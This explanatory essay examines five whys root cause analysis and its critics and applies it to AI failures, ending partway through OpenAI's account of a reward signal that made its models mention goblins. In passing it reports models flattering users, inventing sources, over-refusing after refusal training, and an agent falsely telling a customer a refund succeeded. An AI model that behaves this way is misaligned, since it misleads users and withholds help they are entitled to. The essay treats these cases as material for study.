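# Five Whys Analysis When the Answer Is "The Model Learned It"

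## How five whys works and how a model comes to behave as it does

Five whys is a method of incident analysis. An investigator asks why a problem occurred, then asks why about each answer in turn, by convention five times in all, until an answer seems to be the source of the problem. The series of answers is called the chain, and each "because" in it is a link. The root cause is the answer where the investigator stops and which the remedy is meant to address. The method comes from Japanese car manufacturing, and hospitals and software companies now also use it to study accidents and outages.

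People who investigate AI failures also need to trace a harm to its source. Many of these failures involve language models, which are programs that produce text after training on a very large collection of it. When a model flatters a user or invents a fact, the chain of whys often reaches "the model learned it" within two or three steps, meaning that its data contained the behaviour or its training rewarded it. Whether that answer counts as a root cause depends partly on how five whys works and partly on how a model comes to behave as it does.

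### Ohno's stopped machine

Taiichi Ohno, the engineer most closely associated with the Toyota Production System, explained the method with the example of a machine that had stopped working. Lean Enterprise Institute's *5 Whys* takes the example from his 1988 book. Why did the machine stop? An overload had blown the fuse, and would have blown a new one too. Why was there an overload? A bearing had too little lubricant, which made the motor work harder. Why was the bearing short of lubricant? The pump that supplied it was delivering too little. Why was the pump delivering too little? Its shaft was worn and rattled. Why was the shaft worn? The pump had no strainer to keep solid matter out, and scraps of metal had got in.

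*The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) quotes Ohno's formula for the purpose of such a chain: "Five whys equal one how", or 5W=1H. The "how" is the remedy. Every link in the example suggests its own remedy, from a new fuse to a new pump shaft, but under Ohno's formula the factory would install a strainer instead, because a strainer protects the shaft, and through it the pump, the bearing and the fuse. The blown fuse is a proximate cause, meaning one near to the harm, and the missing strainer is a distal cause, meaning one further back. Critics in health care object most to putting the whole repair at the distal end of a single line of causes.

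A five whys analysis doesn't need exactly five whys. In Lean Blog's *Even Ohno’s Classic “5 Whys” Example Deserves Another Why* (2026), Mark Graban, a consultant on lean management (the general form of Toyota's methods), counts seven links in Ohno's example, because the first answer combines a blown fuse with an overload and the last combines metal scrap with a missing strainer. According to the Lean Enterprise Institute, Ohno sometimes asked three whys and sometimes eight.

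Graban is more troubled that Ohno did not ask why there was no strainer. He continued the chain himself in a version of the story with a robot and a filter. A worker had taken the filter to repair another robot because the stockroom had none, and the stockroom had none because the stock level that triggers a new order was too low. The remedy then shifts from replacing a missing part to changing a rule about supplies. Graban also reports that his AI coaching tool generated the question of why the machine could run without a strainer at all, which leads to design and inspection instead. An investigator who pursues both questions is branching, which means giving more than one answer to a "why?" and following each of them.

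An investigator must still decide when to stop asking "why?" The reason for stopping is the stopping rule, and investigators often leave it unstated. Graban reports two explicit rules. Tracey Richardson, a former group leader at Toyota's Kentucky plant, would stop once the team can form a countermeasure that addresses the root cause and every symptom above it. She thinks a team has gone too far once the problem itself has changed, for example when "why was I late for work?" leads to the rotation of the Earth. Jeff Liker would stop at a "controllable cause that will make an impact".

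Each answer in Ohno's chain describes something a person could go and examine, and Ohno told people to do so rather than reason it out in a conference room. A mechanic who doubts the link about the pump shaft, for example, can open the pump. Card reports that Minoura, one of Ohno's successors at Toyota, warned that users may rely on off-the-cuff deduction where they should observe.

### From factory machines to AI systems

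Software engineers already use the method to investigate outages. *Using 5 Whys analysis in incident reports*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends it for looking beyond the immediate technical fault, such as a failed database connection. Proposals for AI safety have listed five whys among the techniques to adapt from other industries, along with fault-tree analysis, which diagrams the combinations of events that could produce a failure.

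Practice lags behind the proposals. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as still nascent in AI safety and cites only a few efforts, including one by Mylius in 2024, who used language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports. The third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "root cause analysis" of incidents, but Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, pointed out that the EU had not said how to conduct one or what information to base it on.

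According to the engineering blog post *The AI Incident Postmortem Nobody Writes* (tianpan.co, 2026), five whys works well for a database timeout but breaks when a model gives the wrong answer, because the right next question is never obvious. This is one engineer's judgement, but it is plausible, because an investigator must know what goes into a model's behaviour to ask a good next question about it.

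### What shapes a model's behaviour

A language model is a network of simple computing units joined by connections of different strengths. Training adjusts these strengths, called weights, to reduce the model's mistakes. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour out as instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages, which in practice overlap and repeat.

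Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers gather text from across the internet and filter it, for example to remove duplicates and harmful content. The model then learns to predict text by training on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text, including kinds its developer would never want in a product.

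Post-training covers the later stages that shape how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the two main ones. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the company further trains the base model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. The model can learn a habit that runs through those responses even if no one noticed it.

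In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes responses to a prompt and each response receives a score, called the reward signal. An update to the weights then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and how much each one counts affects how the finished model behaves. Unlike in supervised fine-tuning, where the model copies behaviour that somebody supplied, the model here learns from its own output, so a habit that no person wrote down can spread if it happens to score well.

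A model also applies what it learns at any of these stages to situations that were not in its training. Developers depend on this generalisation because no training set could include every question a user will ask. But a model can also apply a lesson too broadly. Ezell and colleagues give the example of developers who reward a model for refusing malicious requests and end up with one that refuses too much.

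Two further influences act after training and do not change the weights. One is the system prompt, text that the developer places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. In September 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added an instruction to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt telling it to state its cutoff date, and never call the news unverified, when a user mentioned news from after its training data ended. Ezell and colleagues guess that Anthropic may have added the instruction because Claude was giving confusing answers about recent events.

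The other influence is the software that serves the model. ChatGPT, for instance, joins several models to a chat interface, web access and content processing. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that looks up each customer's order history before giving advice. When limits on the number of look-ups block its access, it gives generic advice instead. A customer who sees only the conversation could well conclude that the model had learned to answer this way.

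The software that serves a model also introduces chance. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to them, so the same input can produce different answers. tianpan.co's *The Postmortem With No Root Cause* (2026) describes an agent that told a customer a refund had gone through when it had not. When engineers replay the recorded case, the agent gets it right nine times out of ten. A chain of whys that ends at the random draw explains little beyond that one conversation. The engineers would do better to ask why the error occurs once in ten replays rather than once in ten thousand, because they can change how often it happens.

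"The model learned it" can therefore be true at any of the three points where the weights change. At each point, the claim means something different and different results would count against it.

| Where the cause might lie | What "the model learned it" would mean | A result that would count against this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The collected text contained the pattern | A similar model trained without that text behaves the same way |
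| Supervised fine-tuning | The example responses showed the behaviour | The base model already behaved this way to the same degree |
| Reinforcement learning | The scoring favoured the behaviour | The behaviour is just as common when the reward signal is changed |
| System prompt | Does not apply: the weights stay as they were | The behaviour persists when the prompt is removed |
| Serving software | Does not apply: the weights stay as they were | The same weights behave the same way in another set-up |

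These checks take very different amounts of time and money, and the claims that are easiest to make, those about pretraining, are the hardest to check. An engineer can delete a line from a system prompt and rerun a conversation in minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so nobody repeats a full pretraining run to settle one link in an incident report. Researchers can try the comparison on smaller models, but then they must argue that the result holds for the large one.

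### What "learned" leaves unexplained

Suppose a chatbot adds up a column of figures correctly and then invents a source for them. It learned to do both, in the sense that training produced the weights behind both outputs. "The model learned it" is true of nearly everything a trained model does, good or bad. Even behaviour that follows from a badly worded system prompt depends on training, because the model had to learn to follow instructions.

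Saying "the model learned it" is like saying that a machine in Ohno's factory stopped because of the way Toyota had built it. This is hard to deny, but it is equally true when the machine runs. Ohno's actual answers are better because each identifies a difference that matters. The worn shaft, for example, explains why the pump delivered too little lubricant, since a pump with a sound shaft would have delivered enough. Explaining a failure means saying why it happened instead of some alternative, and "the model learned it" doesn't identify one.

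Including a comparison in a why question usually shows the investigator where to look. If the question is why the new version of a model flatters users when the old version did not, the answer must lie in something that changed between them, so text that both versions trained on cannot fully explain the flattery. If the question is why a model misbehaves in one product and behaves well in another that runs on the same weights, training alone cannot explain the difference.

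### Where investigators stop

"The model learned it" explains little, yet analyses often stop there. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on industrial safety, offered an explanation for this kind of stopping point well before language models existed. Any event has causes, and those causes have causes, so an accident offers no natural last question. According to Rasmussen's *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the causes identified after an accident depend on a pragmatic rule for ending the analysis. His 1990 paper "Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents" says that analyses tend to end at a familiar cause with a known cure, or where information runs out.

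Training fits every part of that description. It is familiar, because everyone in the field knows that models learn behaviors from data and rewards. Cures are available, since developers can filter the data, change the reward or fine-tune the model again. Information also runs out there, most of all for outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how developers build their most advanced models, partly because companies protect trade secrets. Insiders have the data and the training records, but nobody understands the network's inner workings well.

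Rasmussen's account also casts some doubt on the advice to stop at a controllable cause. The advice is sensible for a repair crew, but investigators who control different things will reach different root causes for the same event if each stops at something they can change. A company that rents a model and can edit only the system prompt will tend to find the fault there, while the model's developer, who can change the reward, may find it in the reward. Both may have found a real cause, but neither has shown that there are no further causes.

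### Tested, inferred and assumed links

A chain of whys can read just as smoothly when its links are guesses as when they rest on evidence, so it helps to label each link by its support. Ezell and colleagues treat proposed causes as hypotheses. To examine them, they say, an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it used. Three labels record how far the investigator got in examining each link. One example is a shop's chatbot that keeps recommending a kettle the shop no longer sells.

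- A tested link rests on a comparison that could have shown it false: "It recommends the kettle because the system prompt names it; engineers deleted the name, changed nothing else, and the recommendations stopped."
- An inferred link fits the evidence without such a comparison: "It recommends the kettle because the fine-tuning examples praise it; they do, but nobody has trained the model without them."
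- An assumed link has no evidence of its own: "It recommends the kettle because it must have read about it in pretraining."

Each label applies to a single link, so one chain can contain all three. In Ohno's own example, a mechanic who fits a new pump shaft, changes nothing else and sees the lubricant flow again has tested the link between the worn shaft and the weak pump. If the mechanic then finds metal scrap in the pump and blames it for the wear, that link is only inferred, because replacing the shaft didn't test it. It stays inferred until someone fits a strainer and watches whether the next shaft lasts.

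Testing a link by deleting the kettle from the system prompt shows that the name there made a difference. It doesn't show that the name was the only cause, since the same sentence might have had no effect on a model trained differently. It also doesn't explain how an obsolete product got into the prompt. Finding that out requires looking into the shop and its staff, because no experiment on the model will reveal it.

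## The health care case against five whys

Hospitals adopted five whys from industry. Alan Card, a specialist in hospital safety, sharply criticized the method in a 2016 paper in *BMJ Quality & Safety*. At the time, the World Health Organization, the English National Health Service (NHS) and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, all promoted five whys for root cause analysis, the investigation of an accident's underlying causes. Card argued that the method owed this status to its simplicity, its origins at Toyota and its appeal as a teaching tool, rather than to evidence that it worked. He accepted its use in teaching but recommended abandoning it in investigations, especially in patient safety.

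His argument is mostly about what a chain of whys leaves out. This also applies to AI failures, because a chain that ends in "the model learned it" may be correct at every step and still miss the cause that would have been easiest to remove.

### The monument and the midges

Trainers often teach five whys with a story about the Washington Monument. In Card's version, the monument is deteriorating because workers use harsh chemicals to clean off pigeon droppings. The pigeons come for the spiders, the spiders come for the midges (small flies), and the midges come because this monument lights up before the others at night. The solution is to turn the lights on an hour later. The story works well in a classroom because hardly anyone would guess that the lighting could lead to the damage.

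Gross (2014), in *5 Whys Folklore*, traced the story to Don Messersmith, an entomologist at the University of Maryland, and corresponded with him about it. The buildings were in fact the Lincoln and Jefferson memorials. Water did more damage than chemicals because it seeped into the stone during washing and made cracks spread. Midges caused most of the mess by flying into the walls and leaving dark masses of eggs there. Card's summary of these findings mentions only the Lincoln Memorial and attributes none of the problem to birds. Gross found that starlings and sparrows had added to the washing, though pigeons had not.

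Washing was also only one source of damage. Gross lists acid rain, water seepage, air pollution and littering tourists, and Card adds frost, wind-borne particles and the decision to build in marble. An investigator who answered the first "why?" with any of these would have produced a different chain of causes and a different remedy. The repairs took more than five years and cost $25 million, and changing the lights was only one of many measures.

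Researchers tested one link in the story. For six weeks in the spring of 1990, the National Park Service turned on the outside lights about an hour after sunset on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and at the usual time on other days. Messersmith and two students counted midges on marked areas of the walls. Deseret News' *monument lighting will be delayed to get the best of pest*, a report from the start of the trial, mentions other options if the delay made no difference, such as changing the colour of the lights, so the result could have gone against Messersmith.

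*Midges and the Monument*, an article in the trade magazine PCT, gives the counts. At the Lincoln Memorial, the team found 510 midges on normal nights and 49 on nights with delayed lighting. At the Jefferson Memorial, they found 264 and 52. The counts fell by about 90% and 80%, in line with the 85% that Card quotes. Each week had four normal nights and three delayed ones, so if the team counted every night, the falls per night were nearer 87% and 74%. The two kinds of night alternated within the same weeks, so the season is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

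The trial therefore tested the link between the lights and the midges, but not whether fewer midges would mean less washing, or how much longer the marble would last with less washing. Those links rested on the consultants' studies of the buildings.

The remedy still failed because tourists who had travelled hundreds of miles to photograph the lit memorials complained every day, and the lighting returned to its usual time. Card concludes that the solution was logical but rested on an incomplete understanding of what the monument was for and who used it.

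According to the PCT article, by an entomologist who once coordinated pest control for federal buildings, the Park Service once assumed that the black spots on the walls were mostly jet fuel from passing aircraft. Another entomologist, Ernest Bay, identified the midges in work that began in 1974 and recommended the same one-hour delay. The Park Service used the delay from 1981 until 1988, when the automatic timer malfunctioned and the infestation became much worse. By 1990 it was testing the delay again.

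The teaching story ends with the fact that light attracts midges, but that was also true in 1985. An investigator who asked why the problem was so much worse after 1988 would have found the timer, and could then have asked why nobody restored the old schedule. The PCT article attributes that failure to the loss of institutional memory.

### Three chains for one medication error

Card's main example is a hospital patient who receives a drug meant for somebody else. He adapted it from a paper by Battles and colleagues and wrote three chains for it, each of which a competent team could plausibly produce.

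| Why? | Printer chain | Purchasing chain | Staffing chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody checked the patient's wristband | The wristband was missing | Patients with similar names shared a room |
| 2 | The wristband was missing | The printer on the unit was out of order | Staff could not feasibly rearrange the beds |
| 3 | The printer on the unit was out of order | The health system had bought an unreliable printer | There were too few nurses for an influx of patients |
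| 4 | A label had jammed | It had a poor process for choosing "non-clinical" equipment | A norovirus outbreak had affected the nurses |
| 5 | The printer had a poor design | Staff did not see such equipment as critical to safety | Staff often skipped time-consuming infection control |
| 6 | | | The culture was to "just get the job done" |

A hospital that accepted the printer chain would look for a better printer. If it accepted the purchasing chain, it would change how it buys equipment, and if it accepted the staffing chain, it would change how people work. The method includes no way to choose among the chains.

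The purchasing chain gets further back than the printer chain because it skips a question. The team starts from the missing wristband without asking why the nurse gave the drug without checking one, and so can use the extra "why?" on the hospital's purchasing. But Card points out that nurses may fail to check a wristband for many other reasons, which a team that skips the question will miss. The nurse may not want to wake the patient, the print may be smudged, the patient may be wearing several wristbands, or the staff may distrust wristbands because they are often wrong.

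Card compares the chains with a causal tree, a diagram that starts from the incident and branches wherever a cause has several causes of its own. His tree has 30 pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors, including poor orientation of agency staff and failures in asking patients their names. A team that targets a single root cause acts on a little over 1% of these. Card gives a figure of under 3% because he assumes a more thorough team that runs two chains and targets two causes.

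The percentage is less precise than it looks. The total depends on how finely the person drawing the tree divides the causes, and one of the 75 might account for far more of the danger than another. Card also doesn't set out the evidence for each branch. If all 75 links were assumed, the tree would give investigators more to check without making any of it more credible. The comparison still shows that a single chain omits most of what a wider search finds.

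Card also says that two teams working independently would be unlikely to reach exactly the same results. This is plausible, but he argues it from examples he wrote himself and didn't test it with any teams. His three chains show how easily reasonable people could differ. Measuring how often they do would require giving several teams the same case file and comparing their answers.

### A single line of causes

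Card makes three objections to five whys, some stronger than others. One is that the method forces users to follow a single causal pathway.

Some defenders of five whys say that it doesn't require a single chain of causes. In *The 5 Whys Only Work When They’re Sequential, Not Scattershot*, Graban (2009) insists that each question should follow from the previous answer, but he accepts that a question may have two valid answers and that the analysis may branch. In Lean Blog's *Rethinking the Five Whys in Lean Problem Solving* (2015), he writes that a hospital ward may be noisy at night for several reasons, and that the team may need to list them on a fishbone diagram, which arranges possible causes along branches that lead to the problem. A commenter on the post reports that a retired Toyota executive told his audience to ask the whys only after drawing the fishbone, because otherwise they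 would lose sight of the whole picture.

Mark Galley, whose company teaches a related method called cause mapping, sees nothing wrong when three people produce three different chains. He writes in *Top Criticisms of the 5-Why Approach* that they can combine the chains into one map with three paths, provided that each chain is accurate. Each person is then right that the incident would not have happened without the cause they found. Card's chains fit together in this way. The printer and purchasing chains meet at the broken printer, and the staffing chain joins them at the error.

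But someone has to produce the other chains first. A team that has written one convincing chain won't see a gap in it, because each answer leads smoothly to the next. One reader of Graban's post remembered a team that wanted more training and whose whys always led to "lack of training". Another team might have offered a different explanation, but the method didn't require anyone to ask for one.

Card anticipates part of the defence by describing a more sophisticated practice, in which a team runs one chain for the unchecked wristband and another for the failure to identify the patient by voice. He answers that the tool has not generally been taught this way in health care, and that two chains would still cover only 2 of the 30 pathways. His objection is therefore strong against five whys as hospitals teach it, but much weaker against a version that branches at every step. However, that version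 is hard to distinguish from the causal trees he recommends instead.

Drawing more branches also doesn't check whether the links in them are accurate. Galley says that each chain must be accurate, which assumes that somebody has checked its links.

### A single root cause

Card's next objection is that even after finding the right pathway, a team using five whys must choose one cause on it and aim the remedy there, although accidents seldom have only one cause.

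Galley replies by asking what makes a root cause different from a contributing factor, but he doesn't answer the question. If a cause is something without which the incident would not have happened, every link in the printer chain qualifies, from the jammed label to the unchecked wristband, provided the chain is accurate. The root is then the link where the investigators chose to act. A reader of Graban's post calls the idea of a root cause misleading, saying it is just a systemic cause at the right level to fix now.

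Investigators who use the term "root cause analysis" can easily forget that they made a choice. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) count the name as the first of eight problems with such investigations in health care. The name leads people to expect one cause or a few, and too often they end up with a simple linear story. Peerally and colleagues think five whys makes this worse because it favours a sequence of events over a view of the whole system.

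In an example from a real hospital, an experienced surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. Staff noticed the mistake soon afterwards, and the patient had a second, safe operation. The investigation found that an assistant and the surgeon had each brought a lens into the operating room, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens. It also set up a training programme, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital selected the wrong lens and implanted it in another patient.

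The investigators in this case had named two causes, so allowing more than one root cause doesn't guarantee success. Both findings may have been correct about the first operation, but the investigators also assumed, without saying so, that wrong lenses would stop once surgeons took responsibility for choosing them. That assumption was wrong. This is only one case, and Peerally and colleagues don't say whether the investigators used five whys. Still, it shows how a hospital can complete an analysis, act on it and learn only from the next accident that the remedy was too weak.

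### The far end of the chain as the target

Ohno's formula places the remedy at the most distal cause, but Card sees no logical reason to expect it to be most effective there. If a hospital could make it impossible to give a drug without checking the wristband, a jammed printer or norovirus among the nurses could no longer lead to this error. A device that won't let a person continue until they have taken a required step is called a forcing function. Card believes a bar-code reader with this feature would be more likely than a better printer to prevent another serious error, even though real bar-code readers are imperfect.

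The argument depends on how the causes are connected. A wristband can go unchecked for many reasons, and a new printer removes only one of them, while a control at the wristband check guards against them all. Ohno's strainer was a good remedy because, by his account, metal scraps were the only thing wearing out the pump shaft. When an investigator has written down only one chain of causes, fixing the earliest cause will always look as good as fixing the one closest to the harm, because the chain shows no other way for the harm to happen.

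Card also sees reasons to intervene further from the harm. Changing a culture of "just get the job done" would be slow and difficult, but it would improve almost every aspect of hospital safety, whereas a bar-code reader addresses one kind of error. Some distant remedies are also quick and cheap, such as explaining to patients why staff keep asking who they are. And preferring remedies close to the harm makes sense only if they work. The poster about double checks addressed a cause very close to the first wrong lens, but it did not prevent the second.

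The shop faces a similar choice with its chatbot that keeps recommending a discontinued kettle. It could check every recommendation against its current stock, which would stop the error whether it came from the system prompt, the fine-tuning examples or pretraining. Removing the kettle from the fine-tuning examples could fix the error only if it came from those examples. But if the examples had also taught the chatbot to invent discounts, the stock check wouldn't stop that.

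Of Card's three objections, this one holds up best against the replies. A defender can let the chain branch and accept several root causes, but must still explain why the remedy should target the last cause in the chain. Graban and Galley don't defend that rule. Graban tells teams to brainstorm countermeasures and test them, and Galley recommends breaking an incident into its parts to find the best solutions.

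### Observation and the rest of the process

Toyota's own managers complained about five whys, but they blamed how people used it. Teruyuki Minoura, who had worked under Ohno, was Toyota's managing director of global purchasing when he spoke about the company's production system at a Tokyo trade fair in June 2003, according to *toyota special report thinking* (2006). Toyota later removed an article with his remarks from its website, but *Teruyuki Minoura (Toyota Exec) Talks About Problems with 5-Whys* (Paradies, 2007) preserves part of it.

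Minoura thought the method worked less well than it should because people lacked practical training. When he asked them why something had happened, they would list five causes by deduction. He would then ask five whys about each cause, and they would again answer by deduction. This produced so many causes that nobody could tell which were important. He believed that only observation on the spot could properly answer a "why?"

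Minoura's warning applies to trees as much as to chains. His trainees branched their analyses and ended up with many guesses. A hospital team that drew Card's 75 causes in a meeting room could do the same, so a team using Card's remedy for narrowness also needs Minoura's remedy for guesswork. Paradies, who sells a rival method of root cause analysis, doubts that an organisation could train everyone it needs to Ohno's level of skill.

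Even when people can observe a suspected cause, they may still be inferring its effect, as with the fine-tuning examples that praise the kettle. Midges were visible around the memorials' lights, but Messersmith had to change the lighting to learn how many would stay away.

Graban's main reply to the critics is that five whys was always one part of a larger process. In the version he gives on Lean Blog, root cause analysis is the fourth of eight steps. The team first clarifies the problem, breaks it down and sets a target. After the analysis, it develops countermeasures, carries them out, monitors the results and makes the countermeasures that work standard practice.

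He illustrates the early steps with a hospital that wanted to scan all the records outpatients brought to surgery but was scanning only 35%. Before asking why, a member of the team talked to the surgical department. The staff there wondered why anyone was scanning these papers, since they were printouts from the hospital's own electronic records. The team changed its target from 100% to zero. If it had started by asking "why aren't people scanning?", it could have built an accurate chain of causes and improved a process that nobody needed.

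The later steps are even more important for judging a chain, because they can test a link that was only inferred. If the hospital changes the supposed cause and measures the result against a suitable comparison, it may learn that the cause made no difference. Graban's defence therefore depends on whether organisations that use five whys carry out the other seven steps.

Card says that hospitals using five whys to investigate an incident don't usually follow the full Toyota approach. He also rejects the assumption that a method with a good record in car factories will do well in hospitals, which are more complex and much less reliable. Industries with a "six sigma" reliability target aim for about three errors per million opportunities, while the estimates Card cites suggest that American patients receive the recommended care only about 70% of the time. He adds that by 2016 the evidence for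 Toyota's methods in health care was weak and increasingly negative. Graban has described a better process, but a hospital that uses only its fourth step can't claim the benefits of the other steps.

### How hospitals end an investigation

Peerally and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the later steps happen reliably in root cause analysis of any kind. Hospitals carry out an estimated 45% to 70% of recommended actions. Few studies have examined whether the actions work, and investigators tend to settle for weaker ones, such as reminders, when the fault lies in badly designed technology or poor systems. The teams are usually local staff with limited training in investigation. They work to deadlines of 60 days in the United Kingdom and 45 in the United States, and finishing the report can become their goal.

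Deciding when to stop then becomes partly political. Peerally and colleagues write that a team may end its analysis at "a cause of mutual convenience", one that leaves out anything the organisation considers beyond its remit or ability to change. This adds a social motive to the practical stopping rules that Rasmussen described. A team with the information and means to continue may still prefer an answer that embarrasses no one present.

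Training could easily serve as such a cause inside an AI company. People can say "the model learned it" without naming the manager who approved a release or the engineer who chose a reward, and the remedy is more training, which the company was going to do anyway. The answer may still be true, but agreement among the people who did the work is poor evidence that they have found the root cause.

Peerally and colleagues also describe the "problem of many hands". Many people and organisations contribute to an accident, and some, such as drug and equipment suppliers, are outside the hospital's control. Investigations may then assign responsibility back to the hospital, which can't make the necessary changes. Card's printer chain has this difficulty, since a hospital can replace a badly designed printer but can't redesign it. A company that builds a product on another firm's language model is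 in much the same position.

They call root cause analysis promising and do not want hospitals to give it up. They ask for professional investigators, more involvement of patients and families, and the study of similar incidents as a group. Grouping incidents would help with the wrong-lens case, because a pattern across several operations can reveal a failed remedy that a single file can't.

An undated staff guide from NHS England and NHS Improvement, *Using five whys to review a simple problem*, also sets limits on five whys in particular. It describes the method as a way to conduct a "very superficial review of a simple problem" and calls it unsuitable as a key technique for finding causes in a "systems-based" investigation of a patient safety incident. The guide doesn't cite Card, so it's unclear whether his paper influenced the wording. The guide's page headings still use the title "Root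 cause analysis using five whys".

The guide's example concerns a patient who reached the operating theatre late. The patient had waited a long time for a trolley because staff had to find a replacement. The safety rail on the original trolley had worn and broken, and nobody had checked it regularly, perhaps because there was no maintenance schedule. NHS England and NHS Improvement suggest that a schedule may help, and warn staff to avoid assumptions. Even in this example, a team could follow a second line of questioning by asking why there was no spare trolley nearby.

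Restricting five whys to simple problems answers much of Card's case, but it raises a difficulty that Paradies had pointed out years earlier, which is that it's hard to know whether a problem is simple before you solve it. The wrong-patient error could look like a broken printer until somebody asked about the norovirus. Similarly, a chatbot's odd answer may look like a simple gap in its training until somebody reads the system prompt.

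### Asking "how" instead of "why"

John Allspaw writes for engineers running large websites. In Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)*, he argues that the word "why" leads too easily to "who?" and then to somebody's failings. In his example, a standard one from web engineering, a server failed because an engineer used an obscure subsystem in the wrong way. The engineer didn't know how to use it properly because nobody had trained him, and nobody had trained him because his manager didn't believe in training new engineers.

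Graban discusses a similar chain on Lean Blog and extends it. Perhaps the manager doesn't believe in training because the team is too busy, and perhaps the team is too busy because its meetings are too long and have no agenda. Allspaw would instead go back to the engineer and ask how he wrote the code, what tests or reviews gave him confidence in it, and how much time pressure he was under. The engineer presumably thought he was using the subsystem correctly, so calling his use "wrong" relies on knowledge that was available only after the failure. Asking about his situation may lead to a more useful remedy, such as making it difficult to deploy that code by accident.

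Allspaw also makes a more radical claim, borrowed from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, that investigators construct causes rather than find them, because they choose where to begin asking and where to stop. This is right about root causes but goes too far if it applies to every cause. Messersmith chose to study the lights, and the Park Service could have called the lights, the timer or the location the root cause, but he did not choose how many midges would land on the walls when the lights came on late.

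Professional investigators objected in the comments. One of them, Bill Wilson, wrote that complex systems still have causes, though they are harder to trace, and that his field had long ago moved beyond simple chains and blaming individuals. Allspaw replied that he was criticising an oversimplified view of causes, and that web engineering had not yet moved beyond it. Another commenter doubted that asking "how" instead of "why" would help, since an organisation that habitually blames people could turn "how" questions into accusations too.

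A third, with 15 years of experience in root cause work, explained why people still use five whys despite the criticism. It is simple and free, and it seems to make sense. If the problem doesn't return, people credit the method, even though the problem might not have returned anyway. This is a particular danger with rare accidents, where a useless remedy can appear to work for years. It is also a danger with AI failures that occur in a small fraction of conversations, because a developer who retrains a model and tries a few prompts may see no failures whether or not the training caused the original problem.

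Allspaw's interviews need people who can describe what they saw and expected at the time. After an AI failure, an investigator could put his questions to the engineers who chose the training examples or approved the release, and ask what test results they had in front of them. If the investigator asks the model how it learned a behaviour, it will generate a plausible answer, but that answer is more output to explain, not a memory of its training.

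## OpenAI's goblins, an inquiry that went on to the reward

A company that trains a model can check its own training records, which are better evidence than the model's account of itself. OpenAI did this to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins. ChatGPT's answers to ordinary questions mentioned a "sensible little goblin" or described ovens as "filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

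OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, explains why its models kept mentioning goblins. Days earlier, people had noticed an instruction in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, telling the new GPT-5.5 model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that the resulting discussion prompted OpenAI to publish its explanation. The habit was mostly harmless, but the investigation went beyond "the model learned it" and identified a particular reward signal and a way the habit could have spread.

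### The post as a chain of whys

OpenAI tells the story roughly in the order of discovery and doesn't mention five whys. The chain below is a reconstruction, and its labels are not OpenAI's.

| Why? | OpenAI's answer | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did ChatGPT mention goblins so often? | Most mentions came from the "Nerdy" personality | 66.7% of mentions in 2.5% of responses; a drop after OpenAI retired Nerdy | Tested |
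| Why did Nerdy responses mention them? | A reward signal for that personality favoured them | Higher scores for creature words in 76.2% of audited datasets | Inferred |
| Why did other responses mention them too? | The habit carried over from Nerdy training | Mentions rose in nearly equal proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt | Inferred |
| Why did the habit keep growing? | Outputs containing it became fine-tuning examples | Many such examples in GPT-5.5's data | Inferred |
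| Why did the reward favour creatures? | It rewarded playful style, and some playful answers had creatures in them | None of its own | Assumed |

After finding the reward, OpenAI noted that it explained why goblins were common under the Nerdy prompt but not why they also appeared without it, and investigated that separately. A team looking for a single root cause could have retired the Nerdy personality and stopped investigating. It would then have been unable to explain why GPT-5.5, which never launched with Nerdy, mentioned goblins even more.

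### Where the goblins were

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so both words could still have been rare after the increase.

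A bigger rise in goblin mentions came with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were seeing them. ChatGPT lets people choose a personality, and each choice adds a system prompt. The Nerdy prompt told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human" and to enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all "goblin" mentions.

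The contrast is larger than it looks from those two percentages. Nerdy's share of mentions divided by its share of responses is about 26.7. For the remaining 97.5% of responses, which had 33.3% of the mentions, the same ratio is about 0.34. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response from the rest of ChatGPT.

This shows where the goblins appeared, but not why. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Nerdy "drove" two-thirds of the mentions, but users choose the personality themselves. If fans of fantasy games were especially likely to choose it, their conversations would contain more goblins under any personality.

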